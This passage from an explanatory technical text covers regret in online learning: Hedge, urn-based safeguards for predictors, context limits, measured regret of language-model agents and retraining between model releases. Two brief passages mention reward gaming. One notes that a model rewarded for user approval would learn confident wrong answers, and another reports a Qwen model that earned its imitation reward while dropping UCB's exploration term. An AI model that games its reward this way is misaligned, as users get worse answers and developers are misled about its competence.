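The natural approach is to take the action with the highest expected payoff according to the prediction. If the states really come from the distribution that the predictor has learned, this does at least as well in expectation as any action fixed in advance. (Mohri and colleagues state the result for the best action in hindsight, which their proof does not cover. In 1,000 fair coin flips, the more frequent side comes up about 13 times more than half on average, and no predictor can expect to match that.)

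Against an adversary, this approach fails for the reason Orabona gave for deterministic rules. Suppose the task is to guess the next bit, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. An adversary who can compute the guess always produces the other bit, so average regret is at least one half. A better predictor does not help, because the adversary can compute its best guess just as easily.

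Mohri and colleagues therefore randomise the response. If $\mu$ is the predicted distribution and $U(a,\mu)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ under it, the decision maker chooses $a$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{U(a,\mu)/\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{1}{\sqrt T}.$$

Randomising does not guarantee low regret if the predictor does not use the record. If a predictor always gives the bit 1 a probability of one third, the decision maker guesses 0 almost every time. If every bit is in fact 1, average regret is close to 1.

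A predictor that does work is the Polya urn. Imagine an urn that starts with one ball for each possible state. Whenever a state occurs, someone adds another ball of that kind, and the prediction is the share of each kind in the urn:

$$P(\theta_t=\theta)=\frac{1+\text{number of times }\theta\text{ has occurred}}{|\Theta|+t-1},$$

where $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible states. After the bits 1, 1, 0, the urn holds three balls for 1 and two for 0, so it gives 1 a probability of 3/5. In a game of 100 rounds $\eta$ is 0.1, and the decision maker guesses 1 with probability $e^6/(e^6+e^4)$, or about 0.88.

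Putting the urn's prediction into the response shows why this works. Apart from a small term for the initial balls, the probability of action $a$ in round $t$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\sqrt T}{|\Theta|+t-1}\sum_{s<t}U(a,\theta_s)\right).$$

The sum is the total that $a$ would have earned so far, so this is Hedge with payoffs in place of losses. Its learning rate starts high and falls to about $1/\sqrt T$ by the end. Average regret is of order $(\ln T+\ln|A|)/\sqrt T$ on every sequence, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For guessing bits over 10,000 rounds, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 179 on total regret. That is three times the bound for Hedge with the best fixed learning rate, but only 0.018 a round.

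### Altering a predictor so that it has low regret

The Polya urn only counts, so it would be a very poor model of language or prices. Mohri and colleagues show how to keep a better predictor and add the urn as a safeguard. For each earlier round $s$, the altered predictor works out from the record the average regret that the original predictor would have had by then, and the average regret of the urn. If the original's regret ever exceeds the urn's by

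$$\frac{\ln|A|}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\frac{8(1+\alpha)\ln T}{s}}$$

or more, the altered predictor uses the urn from then on. Otherwise it gives the original prediction. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much evidence a switch requires.

Regret stays low because the original predictor can do only slightly worse than the urn before the switch, and the urn takes over afterwards. Average regret is at most of order

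$$\frac{\ln(|A|T)+\sqrt{(1+\alpha)\ln T}}{\sqrt T}.$$

If the data come from the original predictor's distribution, a switch is very unlikely. Responding to correct predictions can fall far behind another strategy only through bad luck, and the threshold keeps the chance of that to at most $|A|T^{-\alpha}$ over the whole run. The same bound therefore applies to the total variation distance between the two predictors' distributions over whole sequences, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and $\alpha=1$, the distance is at most 0.0002.

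Suppose the predictor always gives 1 a probability of one third and every bit is 1. With the same settings, the altered version switches after about 150 rounds. By then the urn holds about 150 balls for 1, so almost every later guess is correct. The original would have been wrong about 10,000 times.

The altered predictor's weights don't need to change during use. Mohri and colleagues prove that if a transformer can compute the original predictions, one with four more layers and somewhat greater width can approximate the altered predictions. The calculation consists mainly of averages over the record, which attention layers compute easily. The method requires knowing the payoffs in advance, although a version for two possible states does not.

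Such a network is hard to train because ordinary training data would almost never include the cases in which the two predictors differ. Mohri and colleagues therefore mixed ordinary sequences with urn sequences on which the original network had high regret, and trained on the urn sequences only from the point where the regret became high. The networks were small transformers with three layers and a context of 1,024 bits. In the ordinary sequences, each bit was 1 with probability one third in the first half and two thirds in the second.

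On eight test distributions, the altered network's regret was close to zero or below. On its original distribution, it kept the original network's average regret of about −0.16, which is negative because following the change halfway through beats any fixed guess. But the tests did not include an adversary choosing bits in response to the network. The distance between the original and altered networks was 0.76 for whole sequences, far above the theoretical limit. Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds were 0.42 apart. Measured one bit at a time, these distances were 0.020 and 0.016, so the alteration changed individual predictions only slightly more than a new seed did.

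### When the context window is too short

So far we have assumed that the network can read the whole record. Real models have a context window, a limit on how much input they can use at once. When the record exceeds that limit, the oldest rounds drop out.

Running Hedge on whatever is still visible doesn't work. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) cites a proof by Jon Schneider and Kiran Vodrahalli that if the window covers a tenth of the rounds, this method can have regret proportional to $T$ at any learning rate. For example, suppose the window covers 150 rounds and two options, A and B, take turns being right for 100 rounds each. Twenty rounds into one of A's turns, the window contains 50 rounds in which A was right and 100 in which B was. A appears better only after 75 of its 100 rounds. A learner that picks the option that looks better in the window is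 therefore wrong about 75% of the time, while each fixed option is wrong half of the time. A learner with a very low learning rate avoids this because it hardly reacts to past rounds, but it then does badly when A is always right.

Restarting Hedge from scratch at regular intervals works better. If it restarts every 1,000 rounds, its regret in each block is at most about 19, or 0.019 a round. Over a million rounds, the bound on its total regret is about 19,000, compared with 589 if it never restarts. Mohri and colleagues note that average regret of order $1/\sqrt L$ is the best that any learner with a window of $L$ rounds can guarantee. With a fixed window, average regret therefore need not go to zero, however long the model is in use.

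A short window can also prevent small alterations from giving a predictor low regret. Mohri and colleagues prove that for some predictors with a window of $L$ rounds, used for $2L$ rounds, every alternative with the same window either differs from the original by a total variation distance of more than 1/24 or has average regret above 1/24 on some sequence.

The proof uses de Bruijn sequences, which are cycles of bits that contain every string of a given length exactly once. For strings of two bits, 0011 is such a cycle. In this cycle, 00 is followed by 1, 01 by 1, 11 by 0 and 10 by 0. One process starts with two random bits and then follows these rules, and another starts the same way but always produces the opposite of the bit the rules give. In both processes, the last two bits are equally likely to be any of the four strings at any time, so a predictor that sees only those bits can't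 tell which process produced them. If it follows the first process's rules, it will be wrong about every new bit from the second, and if it hedges between the two, it is no longer close to the original predictor.

One more bit of context would show whether the latest bit had followed the rules. More generally, Mohri and colleagues show that when there are two actions, a predictor with $\Delta$ extra rounds of context can stay close to the original and have average regret of order $1/\sqrt\Delta$, up to logarithmic factors. The constants are large, so with $\alpha=1$ and a million rounds of use, 1,000 extra rounds give an upper bound on average regret of about 0.47, hardly better than the 0.5 that random guessing guarantees. With 100,000 extra rounds, the bound is about 0.06.

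### What the guarantee depends on

A network that learned its rule from examples lacks Hedge's guarantee for every sequence, so its reliability depends on the range of tasks it was trained on. A developer who wants the network to cope with options that change, or with users who try to mislead it, has to include such cases in training and check that it learned to handle them. Ordinary language models were not trained to be no-regret learners, so only experiments can show how low their regret is.

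The context also has to include the relevant history from earlier uses. Many chatbots start each conversation with an empty context, so they lose whatever they learned in the last one. Suppose 1,000 conversations each contain 20 choices between the same two options. A perfect in-context version of Hedge that starts again each time has a regret of at most 2.6 per conversation, or about 2,600 in total. If all 20,000 choices were in one shared record, the limit on total regret would be about 83.

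A shared record can be shorter than a full transcript. Hedge needs only one running total per expert, so a system could put those totals in the context and discard the rest. Other learning methods need more. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studies temporal-difference learning, which estimates long-run rewards by repeatedly adjusting each estimate towards later ones. It finds that a transformer with a linear readout needs a context of at least a certain size, determined by the data, to reproduce the method's steps exactly. Approximating them can take much less context. On one task, a context accurate to 0.01 was 88.7% smaller than the statistics the method normally uses.

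Finally, the model can learn from outcomes only if they reach its context. A coding agent that runs its own tests gets the results automatically, but a chatbot doesn't find out that its advice was bad if the user follows it and never returns. Mohri and colleagues exclude bandit feedback, where the decision maker sees only the reward of the action it chose, because their results require it to be able to work out what every action would have earned. DPT can learn from the chosen action's reward alone, but that reward must still be in its input.

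The reward must also measure what we want from the model. If users approve of 80% of confident wrong answers and 60% of hesitant correct ones, a model with low regret when approval is the reward will learn in context to give confident wrong answers.

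## Measured regret of language-model agents

Researchers measure the regret of an ordinary language model by describing a repeated decision problem in words, adding each round's outcome to the prompt, and comparing the model's losses with those of standard algorithms. Results for one model are weak evidence about its successors, so their relevance depends on the age of the model tested.

### GPT-4 with full feedback

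Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4, the newer GPT-4o and three weaker models. In each round, the prompt listed the losses of both options in all earlier rounds, and the model gave a probability for each option. The prompt asked the model to use this history, without explaining how or mentioning regret. Some loss sequences were random, and others followed a straight line or a sine wave. The baselines were follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), in a form that amounts to Hedge, and follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL), which adds random noise to each option's total loss and picks the option with the lowest result.

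In Park and colleagues' tests, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in most cases, and GPT-4's regret was sometimes lower than both baselines'. The results were similar in repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. In explaining their choices, the models tended to add up or average past losses and to randomise, roughly as Hedge does.

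The longest runs lasted 500 rounds. In these runs, GPT-4o received only each option's total loss, because repeating the whole history in every prompt makes the total amount of prompt text grow with the square of the number of rounds. Park and colleagues fitted a curve of the form $t^{\beta}$ to the regret after $t$ rounds. On uniformly random losses, $\beta$ was 0.85 for GPT-4o, 0.60 for FTRL and 0.52 for FTPL. At these rates, a run ten times as long has about seven times the regret for GPT-4o and about four times for FTRL. On the linear trend, GPT-4o's exponent was 0.83, but the p-value was 0.5, so this estimate is too weak to count as evidence.

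### Sequences that defeated GPT-4

Park and colleagues then looked for loss sequences that would make GPT-4 fail. They began with the alternating losses on which follow-the-leader fails, but GPT-4 predicted the next loss from the pattern and had low regret. They then made the pattern less regular. The two options still alternated in which had the higher loss, but the higher loss varied randomly between 9 and 10, and the lower loss shrank gradually towards zero. Any fixed option has the higher loss half of the time, so a learner's regret grows linearly only if it picks the higher-loss option clearly more often than that. A learner that predicted the alternation would lose almost nothing.

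In the other sequence, losses were set after GPT-4 stated its probabilities, with a loss of 10 for the option it favoured and 0 for the other. A learner that puts 90% on its favourite loses 9 a round, while the better fixed option loses at most 5 a round on average, so regret grows by at least 4 a round on average. Hedge keeps its regret lower by staying close to 50–50. On both sequences, over 20 runs each, neither of Park and colleagues' tests could reject linear regret for GPT-4 or the later GPT-4 Turbo.

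The paper also fits a simple model of GPT-4's behaviour that works like FTPL, with the amount of noise estimated from GPT-4's choices. The model predicted GPT-4's regret well on the sequences where that regret was low, but not on the two where GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 can evidently act like a no-regret algorithm, but does not do so reliably.

### Training on regret itself

To repair these failures, Park and colleagues trained transformers directly for low regret. The ideal training objective would be the network's highest regret on any possible loss sequence, but searching for the worst sequence at every step is too expensive. Their substitute, called regret-loss, uses random sequences and gives more weight to those on which the network did badly. In its simplest form, if the regrets on the sampled sequences are $R_1,\dots,R_N$, the loss is

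$$\frac{\sum_j R_j^{k}\,R_j}{\sum_j R_j^{k}}.$$

For regrets of 2, 4 and 10, the ordinary average is 5.3. The weighted average is 7.5 when $k=1$ and 9.9 when $k=5$, which is almost the maximum. As the number of sequences and $k$ both grow, the loss approaches the worst case.

Unlike DPT's training, this training does not require labels for the best action. Park and colleagues prove that for a single linear attention layer, minimising a version of the loss produces a known no-regret algorithm. In their experiments, the trained networks did about as well as FTRL on the two sequences where GPT-4 had failed, although GPT-4 still had lower regret in repeated games. These were small networks that read lists of numbers, so the experiments do not show whether the same training would work on a large language model without harming its other abilities.

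### Exploration with bandit feedback

With full feedback, a model never has to try an option to learn about it. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a bandit problem with five buttons, where a model sees only the result of the button it presses. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. The baselines were Thompson sampling, a greedy rule that tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average, and UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the averages of rarely tried options.

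The prompts varied in five ways:

- The options were either buttons or advertisements.
- The text either hinted at the need to explore or stayed neutral.
- The history was either a raw list or a count and average for each option.
- The model gave either one choice or a set of probabilities.
- The model either answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 usually behaved like the greedy rule. In more than 60% of its 20 runs, each 500 rounds long, it tried the best button at most a handful of times and then never pressed it again. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure. Other set-ups led to the opposite failure, in which the model pressed all the buttons about equally often and never settled on one.

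The only set-up that worked combined GPT-4 with the hint to explore, the summarised history and step-by-step reasoning. In 40 runs of 200 rounds each, suffix failures were rare and the rewards were comparable to Thompson sampling's. The same set-up failed when GPT-4 received the raw history, so its success depended partly on the program that calculated the averages.

Summaries had the opposite effect in one of Park and colleagues' experiments, in which two options alternated for a while and then one of them lost every round. GPT-4 did better than FTRL and FTPL when it saw the raw history and much worse when it saw only totals. The two findings are compatible because the order of past results matters only when the losses follow a pattern. Totals discard that order, but if each button gives rewards at a fixed rate, a count and an average contain everything useful. Deciding what to put in an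 agent's context therefore requires knowing which kind of problem it faces.

### Reading a regret curve

A run of a few hundred rounds cannot establish that regret grows sublinearly, because that is a claim about what happens as the number of rounds increases without limit. Park and colleagues know of no standard way to test it on finite data, so they devised two tests. One checks whether average regret falls in more than half of the rounds, and the other whether the fitted exponent is below 1.

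A learner can pass both tests even if its average regret does not approach zero. Suppose its regret after $t$ rounds is $5+0.5t$. Its average regret is then $0.5+5/t$, which falls every round, so the learner passes the first test with overwhelming significance. The fitted exponent is also below 1, because the initial 5 makes the early part of the regret curve look flat. Yet average regret never drops below 0.5. A decline towards zero and a decline towards a positive number look much the same until the curve of average regret levels off, and the run may end before then.

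Short runs are also noisy. In the five-button problem, a model that never presses the best button has an expected regret of 20 over 100 rounds, and one that presses at random has 16. The difference of 4 is smaller than the standard deviation of a single run's total reward, which is about 5. Ten runs of each model would not be enough to distinguish them reliably. This is why Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted suffix failures, which can be detected in far fewer runs. *DORA Explorer* (2026) reports a similar count alongside regret.

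Average regret can also be far from the regret of any single run. Suppose 12 of 20 runs of 500 rounds never use the best button and have a regret of 100 each, while the other eight find it and have a regret of 20 each. The average is 68. If the runs continue for another 500 rounds, the first group's regret doubles while the second group's hardly changes. A chart of the average would not show these two groups, which matters because a user gets only one run.

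### Training language models to explore

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier attempts to train language models for bandit problems. *EVOLvE* (Nie and colleagues, 2024) trained models to imitate a good algorithm's choices, and the training carried over to other reward distributions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which helped, but less than imitation did.

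Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from 2024. Training runs lasted 50 rounds and test runs 300, and the prompt always contained each option's count and average. They trained one model to imitate written-out UCB calculations and another by reinforcement learning on the bandit's own rewards. They also trained a third by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever it chose the option that UCB would have chosen. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter model on five options with noisy rewards, over 64 runs.

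| Learner | Average reward, 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Best option chosen, 300 rounds | Runs without the best option after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Qwen imitating UCB calculations | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
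| Qwen rewarded by the bandit | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |

The greedy rule, which has linear regret, still matched Thompson sampling's average reward after 300 rounds, even though it had stopped choosing the best option in a quarter of its runs. An experiment that ended there and measured only average reward would show no reason to prefer Thompson sampling.

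Training raised Qwen's average reward to the level of the standard algorithms. The version rewarded for matching UCB did slightly better than UCB, but it abandoned the best option in 6 of 64 runs, compared with 3 for UCB. That difference could easily be due to chance. The reasoning the model wrote before its choices is better evidence of a problem. For an option tried $n$ times by round $t$, UCB's bonus is $0.5\sqrt{\ln t/n}$. The trained model usually described a bonus of the form $C\sqrt{\ln(n+1)/n}$, which does not depend on $t$.

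If an option has had two trials, UCB's bonus for it is about 0.54 in round 10 and 0.84 in round 300, and it keeps growing until UCB tries the option again. With the same constant, the trained model's bonus stays at 0.37 for ever. An unlucky start can therefore rule out the best option permanently. If this happens in 9% of runs and the next-best option pays 0.5 less, average regret never falls below about 0.05 a round. (The model did not follow its own formula strictly, and when it departed from it, it mostly picked the option with the best average.)

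Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the reward. Late in a run, UCB nearly always picks the option with the best average, so a model can earn most of the imitation reward by picking that option and ignoring the exploration bonus. The model that imitated UCB's calculations was more faithful but more brittle. Its arithmetic errors jumped in round 51, just past the length of the runs it was trained on. When its training had included only rewards of 0 and 1, it also made systematic mistakes with negative numbers.

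### The names of the options

Language models, unlike bandit algorithms, receive the names of their options as input. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, and changed only their names between conditions. Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were each tested ten times in each condition, with ten turns per run. A score of 0 means the model always chose the best option, and 1 means it always chose the worst. Trying each option once and then keeping the best gives 0.15, which is the score of UCB1, a standard form of UCB.

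In one scenario, the model recommended clothes to a user. The clothes were named with either random strings of characters or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". These words were either assigned correctly or assigned with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped.

| Model | Random strings | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
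| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With random names, Qwen3 explored about as well as UCB1. When the ranks were swapped, it chose the worst option nearly every time, although trying either alternative once would have revealed the mistake. Gemini resisted the swapped ranks but not misleading names that drew on general knowledge about clothing, which raised its score to 0.56.

In a test with sensible names, low regret, such as the near-zero scores in the middle column, may come entirely from what the model knew beforehand. A learner that ignores the names can't expect to do so well, because it has to try the poor options to find out that they are poor. The model's prior knowledge is useful to users as long as the names are not misleading.

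Warning models in the prompt that names may be misleading usually lowered regret when the names were misleading, but raised it otherwise. Models were also much more likely to switch options after a negative reward than after a positive one, even when the differences between the options were the same. By contrast, subtracting 100 from every reward would not change Hedge's choices. Because each condition had only ten runs, Austin and colleagues do not treat the exact figures as conclusive, but the gap between 0.01 and 0.90 is hard to attribute to chance.

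### Newer models and longer reasoning

The company Xstendyl tested some of the most recent models. In *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), five models searched for good proteins in a simulated laboratory. Each had 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and could use them to test new candidates or to remeasure old ones. A typical measurement error was about 7% of the true value. At the end, each model named one candidate, and only that candidate's true value counted, so the test measures simple regret rather than the total loss from bad choices along the way. The models had no tools, and their only memory was the record of orders and readings in each prompt.

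The table shows results on an artificial landscape and on real data for the protein GB1. On the artificial landscape, the best candidate is worth 8.76 and the search starts from one worth 6.87. The GB1 data are scaled to the same maximum. The scripted rule tries small changes to the best candidate it has found so far.

| Agent | Repeats, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Repeats, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
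|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

All five models did worse than the scripted rule on the artificial landscape. On GB1, only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the rule, and Karim and Keon consider that lead uncertain. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used most of their budget remeasuring candidates, and at least half of it even when measurements were exact and repeating them could add no information. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few measurements and often picked a winner because of one lucky reading.

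The three models that repeated too much seem to have done so because they failed to generate new candidates. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. Giving the models an organized summary of past measurements changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced it in all three. With the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 closed most of the gap to the scripted rule on GB1.

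Longer reasoning seems to help models use evidence more than it helps them gather it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. In each game, players chose among four buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then had to name the odd one out. That button showed red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. An optimal player succeeds in 67.8% of games. Humans and the best language models, such as GPT-5 mini, succeeded in about 61%. Extended reasoning reduced losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Every model lost more through its choice of buttons than humans did.

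*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures regret against a decision maker with correct beliefs, rather than against a fixed option over many rounds. On one of its artificial tasks, GPT-5.5's regret fell from 0.029 without reasoning to 0.005 with medium reasoning. Almost all the improvement came from acting better on its beliefs, which were already fairly accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's regret fell only from 0.007 to 0.005.

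Transformers can learn to choose informative tests. In *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) trained them from scratch to find the best option in few trials, and the resulting networks were competitive with purpose-built algorithms. Language models' weakness at this task therefore more likely comes from what they were trained on than from the transformer architecture.

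### Agents that keep notes

Each of these experiments fits into one context window. An agent that works for months has to carry what it learns from one session to the next, usually as written notes that a program adds to later prompts. Among early systems, Reflexion (2023) stored comments on failed attempts, ExpeL (2024) extracted lessons from successes and failures, and Agent Workflow Memory (2024) turned past runs into reusable procedures. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) credits all three with substantial gains but warns that free-text notes become stale, repetitive and contradictory as they accumulate, and it stores experience as executable code instead.

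Testing whether notes help an agent learn requires keeping its weights fixed and measuring its success on new tasks as the notes grow. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) does this over ten updates, on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Some of its agents retrieve records of past attempts, lessons drawn from those records, or both. It compares these with an agent that writes temporary guidance from the records. Such a test shows whether experience helps, but it does not measure the agent's regret, which would also count its failures while gaining that experience.

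More experience can make an agent perform worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote its notes as new cases arrived. In one comparison, its accuracy was 43.2% with rewritten notes, 50.0% when it could add notes but not rewrite old ones, and 76.6% when it used the raw records of its past attempts instead of notes. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems its notes came from. The models grouped unrelated cases and drew lessons that were too broad, and the errors built up because each rewrite started from the previous one. If every rewrite lost 2% of the important information, about 36% would remain after 50 rewrites.

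*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) studies teams of agents that share a consolidated memory called LLMA-Mem. LLMA-Mem had the best or joint-best task scores in most combinations of model and environment, with a gain of 10.67 points for Qwen3-next-80B on research tasks. Performance was more likely to decline over the course of the tasks with simpler memory designs. These results are consistent with the poor results from rewriting, because condensed notes can be better than an empty memory and still worse than the full record.

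The full record eventually outgrows the context window, though. Some program or model must then select which parts the agent sees, and it may leave out an important failure.

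## Retraining between releases

A developer can train a model's successor on records of use that no longer fit in the model's context. The developer is then running a slow online learner that chooses a new frozen model at each release. A regret bound can therefore apply to the series of models even though none applies to any single model in it.

### Low-stakes decisions

In 2021, Christiano described conditions under which such retraining would be enough. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. To make this precise, let the stakes, $\rho$, be the largest loss a single decision can cause, and let the retraining latency, $k$, be the number of decisions the system makes before data from a decision can affect the model in use. Over $T$ decisions, Christiano wanted the total loss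 to be within order $\rho k\sqrt T$ of the loss of an aligned model.

A decision can have effects long afterwards, so he measures its shortfall by how much worse the final outcome is than if the decision had been perfect, assuming the system behaves perfectly from then on. If we start with a perfect system and replace its decisions with the real system's, one at a time from first to last, each replacement worsens the outcome by that decision's shortfall. After the last replacement, the behaviour is entirely the real system's, so its total shortfall is the sum of these single shortfalls, which a regret bound can limit.

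Christiano sketched the argument for $k=1$, with gradient descent as the learner, and expected larger $k$ to work similarly. The proof requires convex losses, so for neural networks he relied on a heuristic argument.

His target is uninformative until the system has run for a very long time. No system can lose more than $\rho T$, and $k\sqrt T$ is smaller than $T$ only if $T>k^2$. Since there are $T/k$ releases, this condition requires more releases than there are decisions between them. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and the developer retrains after every million decisions. After 100 releases, the system has made 100 million decisions and can have lost at most $100 million, but the target (ignoring its constant) allows a loss of $10 billion. It would become informative only after a million releases.

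### One release as one round

A much better limit follows from treating each release period as one round of online learning. The $T$ decisions contain $m=T/k$ periods. The model stays the same throughout a period, and each option's total loss over the period is between 0 and $\rho k$. A no-regret learner with the usual square-root bound then has regret of order

$$\rho k\sqrt m=\rho k\sqrt{T/k}=\rho\sqrt{kT}.$$

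In the example, this is $10 million, or 10% of the most that the system could lose. The condition $T>k^2$ has become $T>k$.

The limit on average regret per decision is about $\rho/\sqrt m$, which is 32% of $\rho$ after 10 releases and 10% after 100. For Hedge with two options, the constant lowers these figures to 19% and 6%. This limit doesn't depend on the number of decisions. If twice as many people use the system and the release schedule stays the same, the limit on average regret doesn't change, but the limit on total regret doubles.

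The learner must still meet the conditions of its regret bound. Hedge assigns weights to options, and the released model must use those weights to draw a new option for each decision. If the developer draws one option for the whole period, an opponent can discover which one it is and make it fail until the next release. Ordinary retraining is not automatically a no-regret method either. Choosing the model that would have done best on all past data is follow-the-leader, which fails if the better option alternates from one release period to the next.

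Research on delayed feedback gives the same rate. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, describe a method that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002 for feedback that arrives $\tau$ rounds late. It runs $\tau+1$ copies of a learner in rotation, so that each copy has received the feedback on its last choice by the time its turn comes round again. If a single copy's regret over $n$ rounds is at most $f(n)$, the total is at most

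$$(\tau+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{n}{\tau+1}\right).$$

With $k$ copies and $f(n)=\rho\sqrt n$, the bound over $T$ decisions is again $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. In *Slow Learners are Fast*, Langford, Smola and Zinkevich (2009) get regret of order $\sqrt{\tau T}$ for convex losses from a single learner that takes smaller gradient steps. Their proof assumes $T\ge\tau^2$, which the argument by release periods doesn't need.

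No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even with full feedback. The proof in *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) repeats each loss $\tau+1$ times, so the learner finds out about a loss only when it has finished incurring it. Real data can be almost this repetitive. Langford and colleagues note that emails and search terms cluster around holidays and political events. A chatbot with outdated facts about an election would make the same mistake in thousands of conversations before its next release.

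Joulani and colleagues do not know whether the delayed bound is also the best possible with bandit feedback, because a learner could try several options while the losses stay the same. A developer can similarly try more than one model in each period by giving a small share of users a different one.

Latency can also be longer than a release period. If training and testing take so long that each model misses the data from the period just before it, the rotation needs two copies, and the bound on average regret grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$, to 45% of $\rho$ after 10 releases and 14% after 100. Christiano noted that some decisions depend on facts that nobody can check for years. With a release every two months and outcomes that take two years to become known, the rotation needs 13 copies, and the bound after 100 releases is still 36% of $\rho$.

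### When the world stays the same

Those figures allow for changes in each option's success rate over time. If the rates are fixed, a handful of well-timed releases is nearly as good as constant updating.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied this question mainly for clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and the results for one group shape the plan for the next. The learner has $M$ batches, and its choices within a batch can depend only on the results of earlier batches. For two options, Perchet and colleagues showed that the best achievable regret is, apart from logarithmic factors, of order

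$$T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}.$$

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to $K$ options, which adds a factor of $\sqrt K$. For a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives these values:

| Batches | Exponent of $T$ | Regret | Decisions completed at the end of each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000; 1,000,000 |
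| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 |
| Constant updating | 1/2 | 1,000 | after every decision |

A learner with a single batch has to choose without any test. With two batches, it tests both options equally and then freezes the one that did better, a design known as explore-then-commit. A test of $n$ decisions can lose a number of successes proportional to $n$. It can't reliably detect a difference in success rates smaller than about $1/\sqrt n$, so a wrong choice afterwards can lose about $T/\sqrt n$ successes. The two losses are equal at $n=T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 here.

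With more batches, the learner drops clearly worse options after each one and keeps testing the rest. After 1,600 decisions, the remaining options probably differ by no more than about 0.025, so the second batch can run to about 63,000 decisions before it adds another 1,600 to the regret. By then the difference is down to about 0.004, so the third batch can be longer still.

Evenly spaced releases lose this advantage. If four batches have 250,000 decisions each and the options' success rates differ by 0.2, testing both options equally in the first batch loses an expected 25,000 successes. With the schedule in the table, the first batch loses about 160. A developer that releases models at regular intervals comes close to the better schedule only if use grows very quickly from one release to the next.

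Gao and colleagues prove that choosing release times in response to the data can reduce regret by a factor of at most about $M^2$, apart from constants and logarithms, where $M$ is the number of batches. They leave open whether it can help that much. For four batches the factor is 16, so choosing times this way could still reduce regret, but it would not change how regret grows with $T$.

The number of batches needed to match constant updating grows only like $\log\log T$, where $T$ is the number of decisions. For a trillion decisions, five batches give a regret of about 1.6 million, compared with 1 million for constant updating. In a changing world, five evenly spaced releases guarantee only that regret is at most about 450 billion. Joulani and colleagues found a similar contrast for delay, which multiplies regret when the data are adversarial but only adds to it when they are i.i.d. With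 a million decisions and a delay of 1,000, regret is about 32,000 in the adversarial case and about 2,000 in the i.i.d. case.

### Tasks with many steps

In reinforcement learning, a policy also determines which states the learner gets to see, and this affects how many releases it needs.

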